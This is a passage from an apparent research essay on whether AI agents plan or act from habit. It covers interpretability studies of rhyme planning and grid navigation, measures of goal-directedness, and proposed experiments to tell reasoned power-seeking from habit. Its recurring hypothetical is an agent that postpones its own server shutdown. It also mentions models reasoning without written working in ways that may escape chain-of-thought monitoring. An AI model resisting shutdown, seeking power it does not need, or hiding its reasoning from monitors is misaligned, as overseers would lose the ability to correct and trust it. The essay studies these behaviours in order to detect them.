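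The steering worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers had also changed "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The edit may have changed the subject of the poem as well as its planned ending, and a model that improvised a line about cheese might produce "mouse" anyway. The experiment shows that information at the line break affects the rhyme in this larger model, but it is weaker evidence that the model had already chosen the word.

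### Several steps ahead without writing them down

Models can also combine facts without writing down the steps. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku first represents Texas and then uses it to answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The circuit also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a chain of steps and a learned association at the same time.

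Finding a path is closer to planning as defined for the grid agent. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a list of connections that formed several equally long branches from a starting point. The target was at the end of one branch, and the model had to name the first step toward it without writing anything else. The model can't tell which branch is right from the connections near the start, so it has to trace the branches internally.

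| Model | Longest path on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with further training on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with a few examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Models that learned from five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing. The limit therefore seems to come largely from how hard it is to discover the method when training rewards only a correct final answer. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps after practicing on short and long paths together. In their own experiments, models trained to write out the path solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

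The small transformer appears to find the first step toward the target by using attention to trace the path backward from the target to the start. But only one branch leads to the target, as in the maze experiments, so a model can succeed without comparing the outcomes of different routes.

More recent models can do much more without written steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), links such improvements to better pretraining and some changes in architecture. A mathematics score can't be converted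 into a path length, but the seven-step result for GPT-5.4 is probably a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

### From choosing a word to choosing a means

A model that writes "like a starving" to prepare for "rabbit" uses a later word to choose earlier ones, which is look-ahead in much the same sense as in the chess network. Full decision-time planning would also require the model to compare alternatives by their predicted outcomes. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents two possible endings, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't show that it drafts a line for each and compares the results.

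The link between means and end is also much simpler in a poem than in a task such as fetching a key to open a door. An agent that fetches the key has to know that it opens the door, and it can be wrong. If the model writes "rabbit" at the end of a line, the line ends in "rabbit", and nothing outside the text can prevent it. To choose "an", the model needs only a learned grammar rule that connects the article with the sound that follows. Many such rules together could produce a good deal of backward planning without any general ability to work out how to achieve a goal.

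The circuits found so far fit this description fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen call the planning abilities they found "piecemeal", because a model may plan for "an" but not for a rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions. This evidence is not decisive, because a general planner could still use different circuits for different kinds of plan.

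*Before the Choice* (2026) makes a related distinction between representing later words and representing the situations that unchosen moves would have led to. Even if a probe can read several valid moves from a model's activations, the activations may only encode how the environment is connected, or the probe itself may have computed the moves.

In a poem, researchers can also start from the rhyming word and trace the circuit back. Power-seeking may not involve such a word, since an assistant could phrase a request for wider access to a company's computers in many ways without stating its purpose. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing circuits from a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion. Researchers would first have to find that direction, then show that a prediction about what the access would make possible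 helped produce the request.

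## Internal maps and useful subgoals in a language-model agent

Researchers can study how a language model chooses the means to a goal more easily in a grid with a key and a door than in a real workplace, because they can calculate the best move from every square. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues used such a grid to test GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model receives the grid as text, with one token per square, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasons in writing, makes one move and receives the updated grid.

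An agent like this can fail because it has the wrong goal, misreads the grid or can't work out the right moves. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goals from ability by measuring what a model can do on subtasks, then checking whether it uses those abilities on a larger task. Arghal and colleagues instead look inside the model for its picture of the grid.

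The first tests used grids without keys. The agent made the right move 97.3 percent of the time on 7×7 grids but 78.7 percent of the time on 15×15 grids. It made no mistakes in open grids, but a third of its moves were wrong in mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent therefore doesn't seem to have a fixed preference for one part of the grid, unlike the maze-solving mouse, which preferred the top-right corner.

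### When the key is useful and when it is not

The researchers then added keys. In the first type of grid, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, so the agent needs the key. The second type has a key but no door. The third has two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. A control version has the same two routes but no key. The agent did about 100 runs on each.

| Grid | Runs in which it took the key | Runs in which it reached the goal | Right moves |
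|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Key, no door | 17% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Two routes, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Two routes, no key | – | 75.5% | 74.3% |

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a simple measure of how much the agent's interest in the key depends on the door:

100% − 17% = 83 percentage points.

So most key-collecting stops when the key has no use. The remaining 17 percent is a response to the key itself, like the second agent's detour in the key-and-door example.

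The 83 points show that the agent is sensitive to the key's use, but not that it predicts what the key will do. The prompt explains that keys open doors and includes an instruction to fetch the key first if a door blocks the path. The agent could be following this instruction as a fixed rule, and the experiment has no equivalent of the lever test to rule that out.

The other 17 percent also has several possible explanations. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress, since collecting keys usually helps in games. This would be a habit. But the prompt for the grids without doors contained the same instructions about keys, which may have made the key seem important. The agent may also have failed to notice that some grids had no door.

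Fewer than 3 percent of the agent's moves in these grids were wrong, and 75 percent of those wrong moves were toward the key. This is limited evidence of attraction to the key, because wrong moves were rare and some would have led toward it by chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so a fair baseline is probably closer to 50 percent than to zero.

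The two-route test is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the key biases the agent's choice of route, but they don't report how often the agent took the same route in the control grids. If it did so half the time, the key added about 17 percentage points, but only 7 if the control rate was 60 percent, for example because the agent tends to try one direction first.

The other comparisons with the control don't fill this gap. With the key present, the agent reached the goal in about four fewer runs per 100, a difference that could easily be chance. The squares it visited with and without the key overlapped by 65.6 percent on average, but the agent chooses its moves partly at random, so two runs on the same grid would also differ.

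### A blurred map of the grid

To find the model's internal map of the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before the model starts to reason. They trained probes to use these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square contains the agent, the goal, a wall, open space, or padding outside a smaller grid.

A nonlinear probe was right about 70 percent of the time. It did best on 11×11 grids, with 75.7 percent accuracy in the paper, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe is also far ahead in the team's conference poster, which lists 74.7 and 31.6 percent for that size and gives 39.1 percent as the linear probe's result on 15×15 grids.

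Overall accuracy mostly reflects walls and open squares, because each grid has only one agent and one goal. The probe labeled the goal's square correctly in 83 to 99 percent of grids, depending on their size, but it also gave that label to many squares nearby. On 15×15 grids, only 7 percent of the squares it labeled as the goal were correct, which implies that it labeled about 12 squares per grid as the goal.

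The square identified as most likely to contain the goal was exactly right in 80 percent of 7×7 grids and 20 percent of 15×15 grids. Even on the largest grids, the average error was less than two squares. The activations therefore indicate roughly, but not precisely, where the goal is.

The linear probe may have done poorly because the model stores the map in a nonlinear form, but the nonlinear probe may also be computing part of the map itself. A linear probe might do better with different labels, as one did for Othello-GPT.

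### Mistakes that fit the decoded map

The map is most useful for understanding the agent's mistakes. If the map wrongly places the goal on the agent's left, the agent will move left, and this will look like a failure to pursue the goal. The researchers calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with what the agent did. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map.

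They conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures comes from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But they also report the reverse case, where a move is wrong on the decoded map and right on the true grid. Together, the two sets of figures show how often each map accounts for a move that the other doesn't.

| Share of all moves | 7×7 grids | 15×15 grids |
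|---|---|---|
| Right on the true grid | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| Right on the decoded map | 90.1% | 78.5% |
| Right only on the decoded map | about 1.3% | about 12.8% |
| Right only on the true grid | about 8.6% | about 13.1% |

On small grids, the decoded map accounts for the agent's moves much less well than the true grid does wherever the two disagree. On large grids, the two do about equally well. If the map were an accurate copy of the agent's beliefs, it should account for these moves better than the true grid does. The agent must therefore have information about the grid that the probe misses.

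Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which reduces a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed for the three, five or ten most likely positions, more of the agent's moves counted as right than on the true grid. This only weakly supports their explanation, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as right whatever the map contains. A better test would compare the probe's candidate positions with the same number of random squares near the true positions.

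The mistakes could also match the decoded map because the agent's upcoming move affects what the probe decodes. The agent usually moves toward the goal, so a probe can learn to use signs of the next move as a clue to where the goal is. If the agent is about to move left by mistake, such a probe would place the goal too far to the left, and the mistake would fit the decoded map even though no mistaken belief had caused it. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the agent's internal map and see whether the move changes with it.

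### Reading the next moves

The researchers also tried to read the agent's plan. They trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once from the same kind of activations. They counted a prediction of N moves as correct only if all N moves were right, so random guessing would succeed with probability 0.25^N.

The best version correctly predicted the first move 41.5 percent of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned, and 66.5 percent from those recorded afterwards. The earlier activations gave better predictions for sequences of five or more moves, but their accuracy was only 7.3 percent for five moves and 3.8 percent for seven.

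These figures are well above random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1 percent of the time, but random guessing is a weak baseline here. If the blurred map showed only that the goal was far to the right, a decoder could predict "right" several times in a row and often be correct, even if the model had not worked out a route.

Unlike the Sokoban network, the agent also can't carry a plan in its activations from one move to the next. Before each move, it receives a prompt that shows only the current grid, and it has to work out the route again. Any plan in its activations could therefore directly guide only the next move, although the model might form the same plan again later.

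Still, the decoder's failures are weak evidence that the model has no plan beyond its next move. That move is usually settled by the end of the model's reasoning, yet the decoder gets it wrong a third of the time, so it probably misses other information too.

The map becomes harder to decode after the model reasons. The probe's overall accuracy falls from 75 to 60 percent, and the share of goal squares it finds falls from 83 to 56 percent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from a broad picture of the grid toward the choice of the next move. A simpler possibility is that the model no longer needs the map at the tokens they examined, because it can attend to the grid in the prompt or to anything it has written about the route.

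### Changing the activations

These probes don't show that the model uses the map, so the researchers also tried activation patching. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was right in both. They then copied activations from one grid's run into the other's. They patched the tokens for the whole grid, the tokens for only the changed squares, and the tokens just before and just after the reasoning.

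Patching one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. These results provide little evidence about the map, because replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer may only copy a move the model has already computed.

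The causal link between the map and the agent's moves remains unproved. Single-layer patching failed to establish it, but the agent may still use the map, since other layers may hold the same information. The evidence is weaker than for the maze-solving mouse's goal signal.

Smaller models trained for the task may be easier to study. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* describes GPT-2 models trained on grids, one to predict steps in random walks and others to produce shortest paths. The random-walk model developed a map-like representation, which the researchers studied with causal interventions. The shortest-path models learned a fundamentally different method. A model can therefore learn to navigate a grid without forming the kind of map that a probe is designed to find.

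### Whether goals can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that better probes would solve the problem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a researcher's model of a system fits that system.

One of their targets is a measure based on behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. For a single choice among n actions, their score is

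score = max over β of [average ln p_β(action)] − ln(1/n).

Here p_β is the probability of the agent's action under a model of an agent pursuing a particular goal, and β sets how reliably the modeled agent pursues that goal. The second term is what random guessing would achieve.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model also predicts this 80 percent of the time, so the score is

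0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that explains why the door has to be removed in the experiment with the key. If an agent's choices affect a final outcome only through some intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the outcome. For example, if an agent decides only whether to take a key, and the door then opens and the agent reaches the exit automatically, its behavior is at least as good evidence that it wants the key as that it wants the exit.

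Rajcic and Søgaard object that researchers can't distinguish a goal from closely related ones. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. Whatever description of the goal a researcher chooses, someone can add a condition that wouldn't have changed the results of any test so far.

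They also give examples in which the measure seems to fail. If the grid contains no cheese, for instance, every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. This example is less damaging than the problem of neighboring goals, because MacDermott and colleagues interpret their score as the amount of evidence for a goal. They prove that the score is zero when the agent can't affect the outcome, and a zero means only that the situation provides no evidence.

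The objection about neighboring goals is harder to dismiss, and MacDermott and colleagues accept part of it. They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers, and that a goal may predict behavior only because it coincides with the real goal in the situations tested. They suggest that interventions might distinguish the two goals, and that studying a network's internal mechanisms could have advantages over studying its behavior.

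### Classifiers that look for goals inside

Looking inside doesn't automatically avoid the objection. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train classifiers to recognize goal-directedness. They define it by comparing how likely a policy, meaning a complete way of choosing actions, is to come from two sources:

G = P(policy | the more goal-directed source) / P(policy | the less goal-directed source).

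For example, the more goal-directed source might be policies that do well on a randomly chosen reward, and the other might be policies chosen at random. For language models, the researchers used a looser version of this idea. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring some copies on every token and others on only one or ten random tokens per sequence. The sparse scoring was meant to resemble an occasional reward, which should favor far-sighted behavior. A classifier trained on the copies' activations could also tell the two kinds of training apart on a second set of problems.

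The classifier clearly detects something about how a model was trained, but this falls well short of showing that the model has a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no independent way to check which systems are really goal-directed.

One of their own tests also failed. They took policies for a simulated taxi and changed 70 to 80 of the actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The altered policies should have seemed less goal-directed, but a classifier trained on this kind of policy rated them about the same as the originals.

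Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this approach assumes a goal leaves a recognizable trace inside a system. Two systems could pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, and a system might not represent its goal as we would describe it. A mouse that learned to find cheese might represent the cheese only as something yellow.

To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. Classifiers given only the networks' weights couldn't tell which task each network had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, because their language-model classifiers read activations rather than weights. Networks with very different weights can do the same thing, and anyone could have identified the task by running the networks on a few examples.

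### What interventions can settle

Researchers can accept much of this criticism and still learn what drives an agent. They need to know which of several descriptions of its goal will predict its behavior when something important changes, so they rarely need a single true description.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish the form in which an agent represents a goal from what the representation means. In their main example, the meaning is a ranking of ways to behave. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" have different forms but nearly the same meaning.

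Reinforcement learning has an exact version of this. Designers often add small rewards for progress toward a distant goal. If each of these rewards comes with a matching penalty for losing that progress, the best behavior stays the same. The original and altered rewards therefore define formally different goals, but knowing which one an ideal planner has doesn't help predict what it will do.

Other differences matter, and an intervention can reveal them. "Take the key to open the door" and "take keys" predict the same behavior when there is a door but different behavior once it is removed. GPT-OSS-20B's 83-point drop therefore favors the first description for most runs. Researchers choose which descriptions to compare, but the agent's behavior determines which one fits better.

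The same approach works for internal representations. Researchers could test whether a network's goal signal represents cheese or anything yellow by showing the network a yellow object that isn't cheese, then checking whether the signal appears and the network moves toward the object. They could also edit the decoded position of the goal in a language model and check whether the model's moves follow the edit. Each experiment could rule out a specific alternative, though neither would identify every condition attached to the goal.

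Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and observe how their behavior changes under different constraints, which is also a form of intervention.

The objection still limits what an intervention can establish, because researchers can compare only the descriptions they have thought of.

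An agent might request more computing power because its goal is to finish this particular task or because its goal is to finish whatever task it has. Researchers may not need to distinguish these goals if the agent would drop the request in either case once more computing power stopped helping. It is much more important to know whether the agent would keep requesting computing power that didn't help.

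## Tests that separate reasoned power-seeking from habit

An agent that keeps requesting computing power it can't use isn't doing so to finish its task. It might have come to want computing power for its own sake, or it might request it out of habit. No single test can distinguish all the possible explanations for this behavior, or for an agent keeping itself from being switched off.

Suppose an agent is analyzing a company's data overnight when a notice warns that its server will shut down at 2 a.m. The agent opens the scheduler and postpones the shutdown. There are at least four explanations:

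- Instrumental: the agent predicts that staying on will help it finish the analysis.
- Terminal: the agent has come to value staying on for itself.
- Habit: the notice triggers a response that the agent learned in training.
- Role: the agent is following an instruction or playing a part it knows from its training text, such as the computer in a story that refuses to let anyone turn it off.

On the instrumental explanation, the agent gives each action a the score

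U(a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o).

The sum covers the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it takes action a, and V(o) is the value of that outcome under the agent's goal. The agent postpones the shutdown if postponing scores higher than leaving the notice alone. The terminal explanation uses the same sum, but V is high whenever the agent is still running, whatever happens to the analysis.

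A habit involves no outcomes. In the simplest case, the agent's propensity to postpone the shutdown is

H = b + Σ wᵢcᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if a cue is present, such as the word "shutdown", and 0 if it is absent. Training sets the weight wᵢ of each cue and the baseline b. A real network could combine the cues in a more complicated way, but the formula would still contain no predictions and no values.

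The role explanation overlaps with the others, because a model can play a character that reasons about consequences. In that case, the model gets its goal from the role and pursues it by planning.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can change five things and see whether the agent still postpones the shutdown.

Researchers can change the agent's goal, which alters V. The new goal must be one that staying on doesn't help achieve, such as leaving the server free by morning. If they replaced the analysis with a long translation, an agent that plans would still have a reason to stay on.

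They can keep the goal but make power useless for it, for instance by arranging for a second server to finish the analysis if the first one stops. Molinero and colleagues measure how much an action helps by the difference it makes to the chance of a reward. Here that would be

ΔP = P(finished | stays on) − P(finished | shuts down),

and the second server reduces it to zero.

Researchers can change the cues while keeping power equally useful. For example, the notice might read "allocation ends at 02:00", which means the same thing but doesn't contain the familiar word.

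Researchers can disable look-ahead by removing the parts of the network that carry predictions. This should also affect an agent that values staying on for its own sake, because it still has to predict that postponing shutdown will keep it running.

Finally, researchers can block the scheduler and offer an unfamiliar alternative, such as a queue that protects jobs from the shutdown. The agent needs to know what the queue does, and researchers should first check that it can use the queue when asked to. Otherwise, a failure to use it may only show a lack of skill.

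| Change | Instrumental | Terminal | Habit | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New goal that staying on doesn't serve | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues if the instruction or role is unchanged |
| Staying on becomes useless for the goal | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues unless the role takes usefulness into account |
| New cues, same use | Continues | Continues | Weakens or stops | Continues if the model still recognizes the situation |
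| Look-ahead disabled | Weakens or stops | Weakens or stops | Continues | Continues unless the role involves planning |
| Unfamiliar means | Uses it | Uses it | Ignores it | Uses it if the instruction or role covers it |

Only the changes to the goal and to the usefulness of power separate the instrumental explanation from the terminal one. The other three changes separate both explanations from habit. A model playing a role can produce the results in any of the other columns, so role-playing needs its own test, in which researchers remove the instruction or change the role but keep the goal and the consequences the same. This is difficult when a single prompt sets both the goal and the role.

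*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition of intention that suggests another test. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good were the same outcome guaranteed under it. The paper's example is a robot that resists attempts to switch it off before it has fetched coffee. If the robot were certain to stay on anyway, not resisting would be just as good, so it intends to stay on by resisting.

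If researchers guarantee that someone will finish the server agent's analysis, an agent with an instrumental motive should accept the shutdown, but one that values staying on should still try to postpone it. If they instead guarantee that the server will keep running even though the shutdown notice still appears, neither agent has a reason to act. An agent acting from habit would try to postpone the shutdown in both cases.

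### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A finished analysis is worth 10 points to the instrumental agent, and changing the schedule costs 2 because it creates work for the staff. The agent expects to finish with a probability of 0.9 if it stays on, compared with 0.3 if the server shuts down and someone has to restart the job. The advantage of postponing is

10 × (0.9 − 0.3) − 2 = 4.

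If the logistic function σ turns this advantage into a probability, the agent postpones the shutdown 98 percent of the time. A terminal agent that values staying on at 6 points and loses the same 2 points also gets 6 − 2 = 4. For the agent with a habit, suppose the word "shutdown" has a weight of 5, a countdown has a weight of 1 and the baseline is −2. The total is again 5 + 1 − 2 = 4, so the three agents behave identically.

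If a second server is ready to finish the job, the instrumental agent's advantage falls to 10 × (0.9 − 0.9) − 2 = −2. If instead the notice doesn't contain the word "shutdown", the habit's score falls to 1 − 2 = −1.

| Situation | Instrumental | Terminal | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notice | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Second server available | 12% | 98% | 98% |
| Notice reworded | 98% | 98% | 27% |

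Two tests are enough to distinguish the agents, provided that each agent believes what the researchers tell it. If the instrumental agent doubts the second server and estimates the chance of success without itself at 0.6, its advantage is 1, and it still postpones the shutdown 73 percent of the time. Researchers who didn't check its beliefs might mistake this for a habit.

### Poisoned sugar and unrewarded levers

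Changing an agent's goal corresponds to outcome devaluation in animals, and making power useless corresponds to contingency degradation. Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) reports the original devaluation experiments, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and received another food for free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other group an aversion to the free food, by letting the rats eat that food and injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

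A test of an AI agent should copy two features of this design. First, both groups of rats developed an aversion to a food, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference between them. The test of an AI agent should likewise include a comparison in which the researchers cancel an unrelated task. Second, the lever no longer delivered anything during the test, so the rats couldn't learn from new experience that it now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. For the same reason, the AI agent should get no feedback or further training during its test.

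The distance between an action and its reward can also affect the result. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. They made half the rats ill immediately afterwards and the other half six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the action nearer the reward less often than the other group, but performed the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness also cut back on the earlier action.

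An animal may keep taking an early step toward an outcome because it has not yet learned what the outcome is now worth. Gaining power is usually an early step toward a goal, so an agent might also keep seeking power for a while after its goal has changed, even if the behavior isn't a habit in the strict sense.

Researchers should run both devaluation and contingency degradation tests, because an animal can pass one and fail the other. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which damage to parts of the hippocampus, or to certain brain connections, left rats insensitive to contingency degradation but still sensitive to devaluation.

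Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a human counterpart to disabling look-ahead. People in experiments fell back on habits when forced to respond very quickly, but the same people acted in line with their goals when they had more time. Researchers could similarly limit how much a language model writes before it acts, though the model could still do any planning that doesn't require writing.

### When a reward should make you switch

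Devaluation changes an outcome's value once, which makes it hard to measure how much planning and habit each contribute. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that separates them repeatedly. Seventeen people made choices in 201 rounds. In each round, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own screen 70 percent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 percent of the time. There they made a second choice that might earn money, and the odds of winning drifted throughout the task.

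The revealing rounds are those in which a symbol leads to its unusual screen and the person wins. Someone who simply repeats rewarded choices will pick the same symbol again. Someone who plans will lean toward the other symbol, because it is the more reliable way back to the screen that paid. A planner values each symbol at

0.7 × (best odds on its usual screen) + 0.3 × (best odds on the other screen).

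Suppose symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, while symbol B does the reverse. A person estimates the chance of winning at 0.6 on the pink screen and 0.4 on the blue one, so A is worth 0.54 and B is worth 0.46. They choose A, land on the blue screen, win, and raise their estimate for the blue screen to 0.7. A is now worth 0.63 and B is worth 0.67, so a planner switches to B even though they just won after choosing A.

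Participants used both planning and reinforcement. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two to each person's choices, the median weight was 39 percent for planning and 61 percent for reinforcement.

An equivalent test for power-seeking could let an agent choose between two requests, one that usually brings a large amount of computing power and one that usually brings a small amount. Occasionally the first request would bring only a small amount, and the agent would still complete the task. An agent driven by reinforcement would then become more likely to repeat the first request. A planner would raise its estimate of what it can do with a small amount and lean toward the second request.

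The design has a weakness that would also affect this version. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) found in simulations that strategies without planning can look like planning under certain conditions. For example, a person might learn the rule "if the blue screen has led to rewards lately, choose B". To prevent this, *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a variant that occasionally swaps which symbol usually leads to which screen. After a swap, the rule stops working, but a planner can adapt.

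Someone who can plan may still get a low planning score if planning brings no extra reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* simulated the original two-step task and found that planning earned no more than model-free reinforcement learning. A test for power-seeking should therefore reward planning enough to justify the effort.

### Adapting the tests to language models

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation experiment for AI agents. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, rewarding particular responses to particular cues. They would then make one of the rewards worthless and test both copies without feedback.

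An agent may keep responding because its habit is too strong or because it never properly learned which response earns which reward. Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing that knowledge and then silencing the pathway that links cues directly to responses. Silencing the pathway should make the agent sensitive to the reward's value again if the problem is a strong habit, but not if it is poor knowledge. Similarly, an agent that postpones a shutdown despite the second server may not understand what that server does.

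One review of 43 studies treats the training text as the most important alternative explanation for a language model's behavior. A model that has read how people behave in some situation may reproduce that behavior without anything like the process that causes it in people. The studies described machines in psychiatric language or tried to produce similar conditions in them, and none of those on models trained on text had tested whether the training text explained the results.

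One check is to ask models from other developers to predict an experiment's result from its materials. In one study, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both the direction and the size of these changes, so the result can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of familiar text.

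One proposed test for behavior that comes from further training uses a "told copy", which is the model as it was before that training, with a description of the training in its prompt. If training makes a model resist shutdown and the told copy also resists, the training may have had no more effect than the description. If only the trained model resists, it could still be playing a character that training strengthened. Researchers can test for this by removing an internal feature associated with the character and checking whether the resistance remains.

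Changing a prompt can also change more than the researchers intend. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, their definition of intention implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user had that knowledge. They suggest that the added sentence may instead have helped GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

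Telling an agent that a second server will finish its work might also suggest that the staff want the first server switched off. A fair comparison would use almost the same message but say that the second server will finish a different analysis. If the agent stops postponing the shutdown only after the original message, its behavior probably depends on whether staying on is useful.

### What evidence from inside the network must contain

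Interpretability could provide more direct evidence. To show that the agent postponed the shutdown because it had reasoned that staying on would serve its goal, researchers would need to find four things:

- a representation of the goal, such as a finished analysis
- a predicted consequence, such as that the analysis will remain unfinished if the server shuts down
- a link through which the goal and the prediction together make the agent more likely to postpone the shutdown
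- proof that this link governs the behavior, for instance that changing the prediction inside the network makes the agent leave the notice alone.

Studies have shown parts of this in different networks. In the maze-solving mouse, researchers found a goal signal and could redirect the mouse by moving that signal. The chess network represents later moves that affect its choice of first move, and some language models represent an upcoming rhyme that affects the words before it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* recovered the rough position of a goal from an agent's activations but did not prove that the agent uses this information.

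The Sokoban network comes closest to having all four, because targets and obstacles affect which route it follows, and editing a route usually redirects the box. But its goal is fixed, and its predictions mostly concern whether a route is open. None of these studies found a network predicting how its own shutdown would affect its goal.

A test must also show that the predicted benefit drives the behavior, because a network can predict a benefit and act for another reason. In some chess puzzles, a network's look-ahead favors the winning move, but a preference for safe play overrides it.

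Research on learned helplessness shows how much an internal intervention can add to behavioral evidence. As Schulz and Scheuber recount, dogs that received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape from shocks they could have ended. For decades, researchers thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. But animals might instead become passive by default during prolonged shocks and learn to suppress that response when they have control. Both theories predicted the same behavior in every such experiment.

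Researchers distinguished between the theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but in a new task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which the default theory predicted.

### Whether good enough heuristics are planning

The distinction between planning and habit might disappear in a capable system. If an agent's heuristics choose good means in every situation, including new ones, planning may have nothing to add. Two theorems lend this some support. Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents must have learned how their environment behaves. Ward and colleagues proved that for a "robustly optimal" agent, which always responds optimally to changes in its environment, the intentions we would infer from its behavior match those that follow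 from its beliefs and goals. This second proof also assumes that the agent changes its behavior only when it benefits.

The objection is right that planning doesn't require a special component. The Sokoban network, for example, builds its plans from small local rules. Under the definition used here, an agent is planning if its heuristics together represent what its actions would lead to and those representations determine its choice, even if each part of the mechanism looks like a heuristic.

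Heuristics can work well without predicting consequences, as long as the situations resemble those in training. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts determine whether staying on is useful. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or slightly more than a million. An agent that has learned separate responses to the common combinations may do well almost all the time but still resist shutdown pointlessly in a rare one, whereas an agent that predicts consequences can use the same knowledge in every case. Ward and colleagues' theorem doesn't remove this difference, because it assumes that agents are robustly optimal, and real agents are not. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far this assumption holds for language models.

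### Whether goals can be separated from means

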